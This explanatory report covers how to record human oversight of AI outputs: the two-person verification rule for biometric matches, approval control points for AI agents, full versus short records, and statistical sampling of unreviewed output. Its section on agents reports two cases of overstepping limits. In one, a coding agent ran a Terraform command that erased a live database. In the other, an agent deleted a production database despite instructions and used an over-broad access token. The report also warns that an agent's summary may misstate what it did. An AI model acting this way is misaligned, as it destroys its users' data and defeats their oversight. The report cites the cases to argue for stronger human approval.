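artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, which reproduces the explanation in the Act's preamble, gives the reason as the significant consequences that a wrong match can have for a person. The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital also allows the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically, to avoid unnecessary burden or delay.

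Having two people verify a match separately reduces false confirmations only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1% (0.10 × 0.10). If the second person always agrees with the first, the rate stays at 10%. Two people looking at the same blurred picture will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure is likely to fall between 1% and 10%. A second check can also reject more true matches. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5% of them, again independently, the pair will reject almost 10% (1 − 0.95²).

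Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the log to identify both people who checked the result, but their names do not show whether they worked separately. A useful record would also include each person's answer, when they gave it, the images they compared, and whether they could see the other's answer before giving their own.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are probably some of the main uses of such systems, so the exception could be large. An authority that relies on it should cite the law in the record, so that an outsider who finds only one name can see why.

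Many face-matching systems fall outside the rule. For example, the European Commission says that cameras detecting banned visitors at a stadium entrance are not "remote" because people actively step in front of them. The rule also excludes biometric verification, such as checking a claimant's face against their own passport photograph.

Like Article 12, the rule will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex. The rule also has the same exemption for older systems and the same 2030 deadline for public authorities.

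### Agents and control points

A summary has no effect until a person acts on it. An AI agent can itself send a letter or change a claim, so approval has to come at chosen points during its work.

The FRC calls these control points. An agent may reach one when it has an intermediate output ready, before it takes a certain kind of action, or after a set time or amount of activity. The person overseeing it can then authorise the step, choose a different one or stop the agent. The FRC warns that these decisions can themselves cause errors if the person does not understand the task, lacks technical knowledge or trusts the agent too readily. The record therefore needs evidence of the approver's competence at control points too.

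In one of the FRC's examples, a contract-review tool refers a passage to a person whenever its confidence in classifying the passage is low. The imaginary firm tests this beforehand with deliberately ambiguous contracts. The arrangement is sensible for difficult passages, but a confident mistake would never reach a person. Actions with serious consequences therefore need a control point that does not depend on the model's confidence.

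IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, similarly recommends in its 2026 framework for agents that humans approve significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and that human oversight be audited regularly. According to *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. Reversibility seems a better guide, because a simple command can erase a database.

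Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs code, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation treated the live system as safe to delete. Instead of just clearing up duplicates, it erased the network, the services and a database with years of course data. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev traces the loss to a command that the agent ran in Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff, and later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish.

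"Remove the duplicates" would have been reasonable to authorise, but a reader who found only that in the record would conclude that the duplicates were gone and the live system was still there. The record needs a separate field for the action taken, and that entry should come from the system the agent changed, because the agent's closing summary may just repeat the task.

An approver also needs to see more than a description before agreeing. The entry for a control point should contain the step requested, its target, the arguments (the exact values the agent will supply), the limits granted and the result. If the entry had given the target as "live course database", someone could have stopped the command. The full log of the agent's steps belongs with the input.

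For each limit, the record should also state whether software enforces it or it is only an instruction to the model. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes an agent that deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. Techzine reports that, according to the founder, the agent was working in a test environment and used an access token that was meant for a limited function but gave it broad permissions.

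### Approving one step or a class of steps

Approving every step gives the clearest record, but the number of approvals quickly becomes unmanageable. Suppose the benefits office has an agent prepare 40 claims a day, with 25 steps for each. At 20 seconds each, the 1,000 approvals would take more than five and a half hours. Anyone approving requests for that long would probably stop reading them.

If 22 of the 25 steps only read documents, the office could approve those as a class. The other three steps, which save the summary, update the claim and send the letter, would need 120 individual approvals. The approver could spend two minutes on each and finish in four hours.

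| Field | Approval of one step | Approval of a class of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step requested | Send a decision letter | Read documents |
| Target | One claimant, at the address on the claim | The folders of the 40 claims assigned that day |
| Arguments | The approved letter, identified by its fingerprint | Any document in those folders |
| Limits granted | Once, before 17:00 | Reading only; at most 30 reads per claim; until 18:00 |
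| Result | Posted at 15:42, according to the mailing system | 880 reads; software blocked 3 requests for other claims' folders |

When an approval covers a class of actions, nobody reviews each step beforehand, so the record has to show that every step belonged to the class. It needs to define the class and what it excludes, state who approved it and until when, and link each step to that approval. It should also list the requests that software blocked and what staff did about them. For example, someone should check whether three attempts to open other people's files were harmless errors in folder numbers.

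The definition has to be precise enough for software to test. Software can test "Read documents in this claim's folder" by comparing folder numbers. It cannot test "Delete duplicates", because someone first has to judge what counts as a duplicate, and an agent that gets this wrong would appear to be within its limits. The office could let the agent propose a list of duplicates under a class approval, then have a person approve deleting the items on it.

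## How much to record for low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

The benefits record had nearly forty fields by the time the award letter went out. That seems reasonable for a decision about someone's income, but nobody would fill in that many for the notes of a team meeting. An office therefore needs a rule for choosing between a full record and a short one. Staff have to apply the rule before they start checking, because some entries, such as the time a review began, are hard to supply afterwards.

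### Four questions

Staff can choose the level by asking four questions about the output and its intended use.

- How bad would an error be? The answer should reflect the worst mistake the model could plausibly make, such as one wrong digit in an income, rather than a typical one.
- Could someone reverse it? A second email can correct a wrong date in the first, but a missed court deadline may be beyond repair.
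- Does the output affect a person's rights, or something of similar importance such as their job or home?
- Would someone downstream catch the error? This counts only if whoever uses the output next will compare it with the original evidence before it does any harm.

An output that affects a person's rights needs a full record. Any other output needs one if an error would be serious and either hard to reverse or unlikely to be noticed in time. The rest need only a short record. If staff cannot tell whether one of these conditions applies, they should assume it does.

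Suppose a model drafts a £60,000 order for laptops. The finance team compares every order with the supplier's quote before it goes out, and the supplier accepts cancellations. A short record is enough, because finance would probably catch a wrong quantity and the office could still cancel. If finance stops comparing them, the same order needs a full record.

No law prescribes this rule, but UK guidance helps with the question about rights. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), suggests what to consider when an organisation is unsure whether a decision significantly affects someone, including finances, employment, health, education, housing, essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. In one of its examples, a system freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud. The bank can lift the freeze the next day, but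 the customer may already have missed a rent payment, so being able to reverse a decision does not make it low-stakes.

The same kind of decision can be trivial for one person and serious for another. The ICO advises organisations to apply its safeguards to all such decisions unless they can reliably tell which people are seriously affected. The same approach suits records, since sorting claimants by how seriously they are affected would require another judgement about each one, which the office could get wrong.

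An appeal does not count as someone downstream catching the error, because it comes after the decision.

### A summary that ends up in a dismissal

Borderline cases often arise because someone finds a new use for an old output. Suppose a manager asks a model in March to summarise a year of clock-in data so that he can plan shifts. A short record is enough for this use, because an error would produce an awkward rota that staff would complain about and he could change the following week.

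In September, the personnel department considers dismissing one of the manager's staff. Its policy allows dismissal after ten late arrivals in a year, and the March summary lists 11 for her. The figure now affects her job, so the department needs a new check and a full record. It cannot fill in the missing fields of the March record, because the manager never compared the 11 with anything.

When the department opens the clock-in data, it finds that the employee was late seven times, not the eleven the model counted. On the other four days her shift started later than usual, but the model used the normal start time. The ICO's draft gives a milder example, in which an HR manager reviews clocking-in data before deciding to warn an employee about lateness. It treats that review as meaningful human involvement. A manager who read only an AI summary of the data would have a much weaker case for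 claiming such involvement.

A good short record would still have helped. With the note "for planning shifts only", the department would have known not to rely on the figure. The unedited output would show whether the model produced the 11 or someone edited it in later. A new reviewer can repeat a comparison if the evidence survives, but nobody can reliably regenerate the original output. A short record can therefore omit most details of the review, but it should keep the source and the output.

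### The low end: Oregon's policy

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (16 June 2026), a two-page policy document, calls for even less. In its low-risk example, an internal use that does not affect anyone's rights, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if they were wrong. The document suggests checking names, dates, amounts, thresholds, policy references and any conclusions.

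In many cases, staff do not have to create a new record, because sending the document, signing it off or closing a ticket is enough. A log of who reviewed what and a process for auditing that log are necessary only "if deemed appropriate". For repetitive work such as converting scans to text, checking a sample may be enough.

An existing sign-off can work as a record because Oregon also wants written requirements for each use of AI, specifying what reviewers must check, who may review and who gives final approval. An outsider can compare a sent email with those requirements to see what the sender should have checked, but not whether they did. Any approval stamp has this weakness, but it is tolerable for meeting notes. Reviewers should also be able to say honestly that they accept the blame for any error. This gives them a reason to be careful but adds no evidence that they checked.

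Scanning the output will not reveal what the model left out. An attendee should check meeting notes, because someone who was there may notice that a deadline is missing.

For higher-risk uses, Oregon requires more detailed work on risks and human review, with concrete safeguards, but does not specify what any of this should contain.

### The high end: the UK draft guidance

The ICO says that approving or refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and that the amount matters too because it could affect someone's livelihood or ability to rent a home. Its draft sets out five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person involved should apply them to every decision about someone, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The benefits record contains evidence on each criterion.

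- They assess the decision at a point when their review can affect the outcome. Amina Yusuf approved the award at 15:10, and it took effect at 15:24.
- They are able to influence the outcome. The model recommended refusal, and the office made an award.
- They have the discretion and authority to change the decision. Yusuf's authority comes from paragraph 4 of the office's list of delegated powers.
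- They have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Here the record falls short, because Helen Marsh's entry covers only training on the benefit rules.
- They take the relevant data and factors into account. The record lists the payslip, the letter and the reasons.

The organisation should also keep a record of how the human was involved. The draft uses "should" for the criteria and the record, but "must" for the requirement that the human be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person.

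The criteria describe one person, but the benefits office divided the work between two. Marsh read all 14 documents, and Yusuf made the decision after opening two of them. The draft does not address whether two people can meet the criteria between them. It would be safer for Yusuf to meet all five criteria herself, at least for the facts that decide the claim. She also needs training on the summariser.

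If the human involvement is not meaningful, the decision counts as solely automated, which is not necessarily unlawful. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that the ICO describes the new law as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The office would have to give claimants information about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. If the decision relied even partly on health data, as disability benefit decisions often would, the office would also have to meet one of three extra conditions, such as the claimant's explicit consent. The record of human involvement would be the office's main evidence that those conditions did not apply.

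The ICO had not published the final version by mid-November 2026, so its changes are not yet known. The consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* said final guidance was expected that summer, but the ICO's *Technology* list of guidance in development gives the date as winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its AI and ADM guidance as forthcoming. The previous version stays available until the final one is published, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

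The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In October, the Commission asked for evidence on AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it again recommended that reviewers have the authority to change the outcome, have enough training and weigh the factors that the system relied on. These three criteria will probably remain in the final text.

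### Every field at both levels

In the table, "held centrally" means the office stores the entry once, as the FRC allows for much of the material on an audit tool. The last column gives the basis for each row. "State policy" is Oregon's document, "draft guidance" is the ICO's draft of March 2026, and "guidance" is what the ICO expects of override logs. "Judgement" means the entry is good practice that no rule requires.

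| Part | Fields | Low stakes | High stakes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt and earlier conversation | Optional | Required | Judgement |
| Input | System prompt or template | Held centrally | Held centrally, version cited | Judgement |
| Input | Documents and extracted text | Required, as a link to the source | Required | Judgement |
| Input | Model, version and route | Held centrally | Required | Judgement |
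| Input | Settings, tool calls, number of runs | Optional | Required | Judgement |
| Input | Time of the run | Required | Required | Judgement |
| Input | Output before edits | Required | Required | Judgement |
| Reviewer | Name | Required | Required | State policy (low), draft guidance (high) |
| Reviewer | Role and competence, including training on the system | Held centrally | Required | State policy (low), draft guidance (high) |
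| Reviewer | Material open | Optional | Required | Draft guidance |
| Reviewer | Independence, automated checks, start and end times, signature with fingerprint | Optional | Required | Judgement |
| Reviewer | Own judgement before seeing the output | Optional | Optional | Judgement |
| Reviewer | Catch rate for seeded errors, error rate of any checking software | Optional | Held centrally | Judgement |
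| Criteria | Text of the criteria | Held centrally | Held centrally, version cited | State policy (low), judgement (high) |
| Criteria | What the reviewer checked, with results | Required, in one line | Required, for each criterion | Judgement |
| Criteria | What nobody checked | Optional | Required | Judgement |
| Discrepancies | All fields for each discrepancy, including the second check and the search for related errors | Optional | Required | Judgement |
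| Discrepancies | Override, with the reason | Optional | Required | Guidance |
| Action | Result and permitted use | Required, in one line | Required | Judgement |
| Action | Version covered, conditions, limits, expiry | Optional | Required | Judgement |
| Action | Approver and source of authority | Held centrally | Required | State policy (low), draft guidance (high) |
| Action | Reasons | Optional | Required | Guidance |
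| Action | Time of approval, action taken | Required, from the software | Required | State policy (low), draft guidance (high) |

Most of the table is based on judgement. Even the rows based on guidance required some interpretation, because the ICO asks for a record of human involvement in its draft but doesn't list the fields. An organisation under a stricter rule must also record whatever that rule requires, as users of remote biometric identification will have to under Article 12(3) of the EU's AI Act.

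### A short record: meeting notes for six colleagues

Tom Reid uses AI to draft the notes of a team meeting and emails them to six colleagues. The email and two files that the meeting software saves are the record.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Line at the top of the email | "AI drafted these notes. I checked the three deadlines, the names beside them and the £4,000 training budget against the recording; all correct. For planning October's work only." |
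| Sender and time | Tom Reid, 16 September 2026, 11:20, from the mail system |
| Recipients | Six colleagues, five of whom attended the meeting |
| Source | Link to the recording |
| Output before edits | The AI's draft of 11:04, saved by the meeting software |

Reid types three sentences, and software fills in the rest. A wrong deadline would be a nuisance, but five of the recipients could spot it and another email would correct it. If his manager later wants to use the notes in someone's appraisal, she can see from the last sentence that they need another check first.

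### A full record: the benefits claim

The full record contains the entries from each part of the benefits check, plus one for the training on the summariser that the draft guidance calls for.

| Part | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | "Summarise this file and recommend a decision." |
| Input | Template | "Claim summary", version 3.2 |
| Input | Documents | All 14 original files with their extracted text; the software extracted none from the scanned letter |
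| Input | Model | Requested: "latest". Answered: version of 3 August 2026, through a cloud provider |
| Input | Settings and tools | Temperature 0; reply ended before the length limit; one lookup returned a £1,900 income limit |
| Input | Run | 14 September 2026, 10:42; one run |
| Input | Output before edits | Full text kept: income £2,340, no child, refusal recommended |
| Reviewer | Name and role | Helen Marsh, decision officer |
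| Reviewer | Competence | Income and household rules, March 2026; no training on self-employed accounts |
| Reviewer | Training on the summariser | Marsh and Amina Yusuf, June 2026, covering wrong figures and missing facts |
| Reviewer | Independence | Did not write the prompt or the template |
| Reviewer | Evidence of review | Summary and all 14 original files open, 14:05 to 14:31; no automated checks |
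| Reviewer | Signature | 14:31, for the original and corrected summaries, with fingerprints |
| Reviewer | Team catch rate | August 2026: 18 of 30 seeded errors |
| Criteria | Version | Claim summary criteria 2.1, in force from 1 September 2026 |
| Criteria | Failed | Income: summary £2,340, August payslip £1,340. Household: child missing. Recommendation: rests on the wrong income |
| Criteria | Passed | Savings: £600 in summary and bank statements. Income limit: £1,900 in the manual, and it applies to this household. Other facts: each traced to a page. Consistency: no contradictions |
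| Criteria | Not checked | Whether the payslip is genuine; income that the file does not mention; the paragraph on health, which does not affect this decision |
| Discrepancy 1 | Error and evidence | "Monthly income: £2,340"; the payslip's net pay line has £1,340. Decisive. Likely cause: the model |
| Discrepancy 1 | Resolution | Marsh corrected the figure at 14:22 and marked the refusal as unsupported; Tom Reid checked the correction at 14:50 |
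| Discrepancy 1 | Related errors | Other figures in this summary match the file |
| Discrepancy 2 | Error and evidence | No child in the household paragraph; page 1 of the letter has one child living with the claimant full time. Serious. Likely cause: text extraction |
| Discrepancy 2 | Resolution | Marsh added the child at 14:27 and reported the scanning fault; Reid checked the new sentence at 14:52 |
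| Discrepancy 2 | Related errors | Search under way for other claims with unread scans |
| Action | Result | Use the summary with corrections; override the recommendation to refuse |
| Action | Permitted | Award the benefit, count one child, send the decision letter |
| Action | Version covered | Corrected summary signed at 14:31 |
| Action | Approver | Amina Yusuf, senior decision officer; delegated powers, paragraph 4 |
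| Action | What the approver read | Both discrepancy entries, the payslip and the letter; not the other 12 documents |
| Action | Limits and expiry | This claim only, not a fraud inquiry; the benefits system calculates the amount; until 18 September, 17:00, or new evidence |
| Action | Reasons | £1,340 is below the £1,900 limit; the letter shows a child living with the claimant full time |
| Action | Times | Approved 14 September, 15:10; award entered 15:24; letter sent 15 September, 09:05; no refusal letter sent |

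### What a heavy record costs and what a thin one risks

Writing this record takes time that staff could spend on checking. The FRC likewise warns that over-documenting audit files can divert time and resources from work that would do more for audit quality. It gives no figures, so an office has to measure the time itself. Suppose the full record takes six minutes to type per claim. At 40 claims a day, that is four hours, enough for about nine more reviews of 26 minutes, the length of Marsh's. If the office has claims that nobody has reviewed properly, those nine reviews may well be worth more to claimants than neater records.

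An organisation that keeps thin records has to rely on its own account of how well it checks AI output, and such accounts tend to be optimistic. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI claimed to check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. The regulator also spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment and, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The findings cover different groups of organisations, so they do not contradict each other, but they are a reason to ask for evidence from individual cases.

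Direct evidence that thin records fail when someone challenges a decision is harder to find. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes a European data protection authority's substantial fine against a company after 171 people complained. The company's system had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the authority found that no human had assessed the cases. The company can still appeal. Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) reports that Uber was fined €825 million over automated decisions, probably in the same case. Because there was no human assessment, the case does not show what happens when someone reviews a decision but barely documents the review.

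In the disputes over Cigna and Deloitte, it remains unclear how thorough the review was. Missing records can also hurt the person who brings the challenge. In the Cigna case, three patients lost claims partly because the insurer's files contained no denial letter. An organisation may therefore have little incentive to keep good records. This is a strong reason to require a full record whenever a decision affects someone's rights, even if the organisation sees little legal risk.

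For those decisions, the office should try to reduce typing before it drops any fields. In the benefits record, Marsh and Yusuf had to write the results, discrepancies, unchecked items, limits and reasons, while software or central lists could supply nearly everything else. The office could time a week of full records to see which entries take longest, then replace some of the typing with menus or automatic entries. The reasons should stay in the officers' own words, because a menu would make it easy to choose a reason without opening the payslip.

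## Documenting a sample when not every output is reviewed

A full record makes sense only for output that someone reviews, and for some work nobody will review every item. Suppose the benefits office scans 10,000 old paper forms in September 2026, and an AI tool reads the text so that staff can search the forms by name, date and claim number. Checking every form at two minutes each would take more than 330 hours, so the office checks a random sample. The record must then explain how the office chose the sample and what it concluded.

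A sample can show roughly how often the tool makes mistakes on forms like these, but not that a particular unreviewed form is right. Even if the sample shows that at most 1% of the 10,000 forms are wrong, up to 100 could be wrong, and nobody knows which ones. The entry for a form outside the sample should therefore read "not reviewed; see the sampling record for this batch", never "verified". If a claimant disputes the date on that form, someone has to check it against the scan.

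### Why spot checks are not enough for decisions about people

Under the ICO's draft guidance, ad hoc spot checks do not count as meaningful human involvement in significant decisions about people, because some decisions receive none. If the benefits office reviewed 200 of 1,000 automated decisions, the other 800 would still be solely automated, however good the 200 were. The draft mentions only "ad hoc" checks, but the same reasoning applies to any sample that omits some decisions, however large or carefully designed.

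Sampling is still useful for testing the reviewers of such decisions. The ICO's audit toolkit suggests testing the review process on a sample of decisions. The office could review all 1,000 decisions, then have a different officer review 100 of them again, chosen at random.

Under the State of Oregon's policy, checking a sample may be enough for text read from scanned forms, depending largely on how the text is used. Sampling suits a search index because staff still open the scan when they decide a claim. If the extracted text fed straight into benefit decisions, a claim could be decided on a misread income without anyone having looked at it. A sampling record therefore needs to state the permitted use, as any other approval does.

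### The fields of a sampling plan

Auditors have detailed rules for sampling. The international standard is ISA 530, and its requirements are the same in the Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), and in the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). The PCAOB's *AS 2315* covers audits of US public companies. ISA 530 and AS 2315 explain how to draw and judge a sample, but they apply only to auditing. For AI systems, the ICO's toolkit has a short list of what a test plan should document.

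| Field | ICO toolkit | ISA 530 | AS 2315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and period | Not listed | Consider its characteristics | Must suit the purpose; ideally select from the whole period |
| Unit | Not listed | An item or a unit of money | No separate rule |
| List drawn from | Not listed | Obtain evidence that it is complete | Must include items that could have been left out |
| Selection method and random seed | Method only | Every unit has a chance of selection; no seed | Every item has a chance of selection; no seed |
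| Size and its reason | Size only | Enough to make sampling risk acceptably low | Depends on the tolerable rate, the likely rate and the accepted risk |
| Strata (groups sampled separately) | Not listed | Optional | Optional |
| Tolerable error rate | Target accuracy and tolerance | Set by the auditor | Set by the auditor, with 5% and 10% as examples |
| Confidence | Not listed | Follows from the accepted risk | Follows from the accepted risk, for example 5% to 10% |
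| Definition of an error | Criteria for testing | Settle what counts and what does not | Departure from the prescribed control |
| Results | Report to senior management | Investigate the nature and cause of each error | Consider the nature and cause of errors |
| Projection | Check that the error rate is within tolerance | Required for errors in amounts; for controls, use the sample rate | Same approach |
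| Action if the limit is exceeded | Manual review, as an option | Further investigation or testing | Reconsider the other audit tests |

An office could meet everything on the ICO's list and still draw its sample from an incomplete list of forms, or report an error rate without saying how uncertain it is. The audit standards fill most of these gaps.

The meaning of a 1% error rate depends on whether the unit is a form or a field. In a batch of 10,000 forms with 12 fields each, an error rate of 1% per field would mean 1,200 wrong fields, which could be in anywhere from 100 to 1,200 forms.

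A sample can't include an item that is missing from the list it is drawn from. AS 2315 warns that an auditor cannot find omitted entries by sampling the recorded ones. If the office sampled only the files in which the tool found text, it would never select a form like the scanned letter in the benefits claim, from which the tool extracted nothing. The office should sample from the scanner's own list and compare the total with a count of the paper forms.

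A random seed is the starting number from which software generates its random choices. An outsider who has the same list of outputs, software and seed can draw the same sample. Without the seed, nobody can rule out that someone drew several samples and kept the one with the fewest errors. Someone could also try several seeds, so a colleague should choose the seed before anyone has the list.

The definition of an error should depend on the purpose of the check. In ISA 530's example, recording a payment under the wrong customer does not change the total that customers owe, so an auditor testing that total may not count it as an error. For the search index, a wrong digit in a claim number is an error because the search will fail, but a missing comma in an address is not.

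### Working out the sample size

The office has to set the tolerable error rate before it sees any results, based on the harm errors could cause. Suppose it sets the limit at 1% and wants 95% confidence that the batch is within it. Under the simplest plan, the office passes the batch only if the sample contains no errors.

If a share r of the forms is wrong, a randomly chosen form is right with probability 1 − r. The chance that all n forms in a sample are right is (1 − r)ⁿ. The office wants a clean sample to be unlikely when the error rate is at the limit, so it sets that chance equal to 1 − confidence and solves for n:

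(1 − rate)ⁿ = 1 − confidence

n = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − rate)

For the forms, n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.07, which rounds up to 299. If 1% of the forms were wrong, a sample of 299 would contain no wrong forms slightly less than 5% of the time.

In an AS 2315 example with a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. This fits the formula, which gives 59 items. If the auditor finds two or more deviations, they may conclude that the risk is too high.

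When the sample contains errors, the office needs an upper bound on the error rate. If a sample of 299 outputs contains three errors, the bound is the error rate at which a sample of that size would contain three or fewer only 5% of the time.

| Errors in 299 forms | Rate in the sample | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Against a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | Pass |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | Fail |
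| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | Fail |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | Fail |

The last row is a fail, but a manager could easily misread it as a narrow pass because three errors in 299 is almost exactly 1%. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%, or about 260 forms. A fail means that the sample has not shown that the rate is within the 1% limit, but it doesn't prove that the rate is above it.

Under the zero-error plan, a good batch with only 0.2% of its forms wrong would fail about 45% of the time. The office could instead check 473 forms and allow one error. This would give the same 95% confidence, and the same batch would fail about 24% of the time.

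The size of the batch makes little difference to the number of checks needed. An exact calculation gives 258 for a batch of 1,000 forms, 294 for 10,000 and 298 for 100,000, compared with the earlier figure of 299. Both audit standards likewise treat population size as almost irrelevant unless the population is small. A rule such as "check 5%" therefore works poorly. It would require 5,000 checks in a batch of 100,000 but only 50 in a batch of 1,000, and finding no errors in 50 forms supports an upper bound on the error rate of only about 5.8%.

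These figures assume that reviewers notice every error in the forms they check. If a test with seeded errors shows that they catch only 60%, a batch with 1% wrong forms will appear to have 0.6%. The office must then check ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.006), or about 498 forms. The catch rate is also an estimate, and if it were 50%, the office would have to check 598 forms.

The PCAOB counts missed errors as part of nonsampling risk, which remains even if an auditor examines every item. (An amended version of the PCAOB's paragraph on this takes effect on 15 December 2026.) *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents in legal cases. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, whose software lawyers use for document review, but other researchers did the study.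 A low catch rate casts much more doubt on a pass than on a fail, because any missed errors would only make a failed batch worse.

### Random, stratified and risk-based selection

In a simple random sample, every form has the same chance of selection. Taking every 33rd form from a random starting point usually works, unless the forms follow a pattern. If clerks scanned them in bundles of 33, the sample might consist entirely of top sheets. ISA 530 also describes haphazard selection, which means picking items without a system while trying to avoid bias, but rules it out for statistical sampling. Under the standard, a block of neighbouring items is rarely acceptable, because neighbours tend to be alike. For example, forms from one Monday morning may all have come through the same dirty scanner.

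Stratified selection draws a separate random sample from each group. Suppose 8,000 of the forms are typed and 2,000 are handwritten. The office checks 200 of each and finds one error among the typed forms and ten among the handwritten ones. It has to project each result to its own group and then add them:

- Typed: 0.5% of 8,000 = 40 forms
- Handwritten: 5% of 2,000 = 100 forms
- Whole batch: 140 of 10,000 = 1.4%

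Dividing 11 errors by 400 forms would give 2.75%, nearly twice the weighted estimate, because handwritten forms make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the batch. Stratifying also shows where the errors are. But showing that each group is within a 1% limit would take an error-free sample of nearly 300 forms from each, so 200 per group would not be enough.

In risk-based selection, staff look where they expect errors. The tool might give each form a confidence score, and Helen Marsh might check the 300 forms with the lowest scores. If she finds 45 errors, the rate is 15%, but projecting it to the batch would give 1,500 wrong forms, which is probably far too many. If she finds none, the other forms may still contain errors, because the tool can give a high score to a form with a misread digit. Forms with higher scores had no chance of selection, so the result is not direct evidence about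 them. Unequal chances are not a problem in themselves. Auditors often give larger sums a greater chance of selection, and they can allow for this because they know each item's chance.

Risk-based selection is often the better way to find errors, and an office can combine it with a random sample. Under AS 2315, auditors individually examine items for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and exclude those items from the population they sample. The office could check all 300 low-scoring forms, correct them, and draw a random sample from the other 9,700. The record should list the two results separately.

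### Changes of model, early stops and awkward forms

A sample result applies only to the system that produced the outputs. Suppose the vendor updated the tool after it had read 7,000 of the forms. A random sample of 299 would include about 90 forms read by the new version. Even if all 90 were free of errors, the upper bound on that version's error rate would be 3.3%. To draw a conclusion about each version, the office would have to treat them as separate populations and check nearly 300 forms from each. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly advise that a new model, changed prompts or a different mix of documents may call for a new validation.

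Stopping early weakens the result. If Marsh stops after checking 150 forms and finding no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 2.0% instead of 1%. Stopping at the first error is fine if the plan allows none, because the batch has already failed. But the forms checked up to that point are a poor basis for estimating the error rate. For example, a first error on the 20th form doesn't mean about 5% of the batch is wrong.

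Extending a sample after a bad result also makes a bad batch more likely to pass. Suppose Marsh finds one error in 299, extends the sample to 473 and passes the batch because she finds no more. Either sample size would be valid if she had chosen it in advance, with its own rule for passing. With two chances to pass, a batch with 1% errors passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If she instead drew up to five fresh samples until one was clean, such a batch would pass about 23% of the time. Auditors may extend a sample when the result is unsatisfactory, but an office that wants this option should include it in the plan and allow for it in the sample size. The record should list every sample drawn.

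ISA 530 allows an auditor to replace a sampled item only when the test does not apply to it, as with a properly cancelled cheque in a test of whether payments were authorised. If the test applies but the auditor cannot carry it out, perhaps because the paperwork is lost, the item counts as an error. A reviewer can therefore replace a blank sheet scanned by mistake, but not a form too faint to read. Faint forms are probably the ones the tool misreads most often, so replacing them would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

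A looser sampling rule can be reasonable when the purpose is different. eDiscovery Law's *In re Lithium Ion Batteries Antitrust Litig* (2015) summarises a US court order on testing search terms. The defendants objected to showing the plaintiffs irrelevant documents, and the plaintiffs agreed that the defendants could remove these from a random sample if they replaced them with the same number of new random documents. This protects confidential documents, but the share of relevant documents in the final sample would no longer reflect the share in the collection.

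Reviewers should not dismiss an error as a one-off. ISA 530 lets auditors treat an error as unrepresentative only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work has made them highly certain that it does not affect the rest of the population.

### Rare errors that do serious harm

A sample of a few hundred will probably miss a very rare error. Suppose the tool has filed one of the 10,000 forms under another person's claim, and a caseworker may later send it to a stranger. A sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including that form. A stricter limit requires a much larger sample. For a limit of 0.1%, the formula gives 2,995 forms, and an exact calculation for a batch of this size still gives about 2,600.

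It is usually better to check the dangerous field on every form. Software can compare each name and claim number with the claims system and send any mismatch to a person. The plan can also treat severe errors separately, so that one misfiled form triggers a wider search whatever the overall error rate. Under AS 2315, auditors should likewise consider what kind of errors they have found as well as how many. Fraud, for instance, ordinarily calls for wider inquiries than a mistake does.

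An overall error rate can also hide a large error in one place. The FRC's web version of ISA (UK) 530 is another unchecked AI conversion. Its requirements closely match those in the Irish edition, but the table of factors that affect sample size breaks off after its header and is followed by unrelated headings, such as "Going concern" and "Our business model". A random sample of sentences would probably have been mostly correct, but a reader who needs that table would still not have it.

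### Precedents from factories and courts

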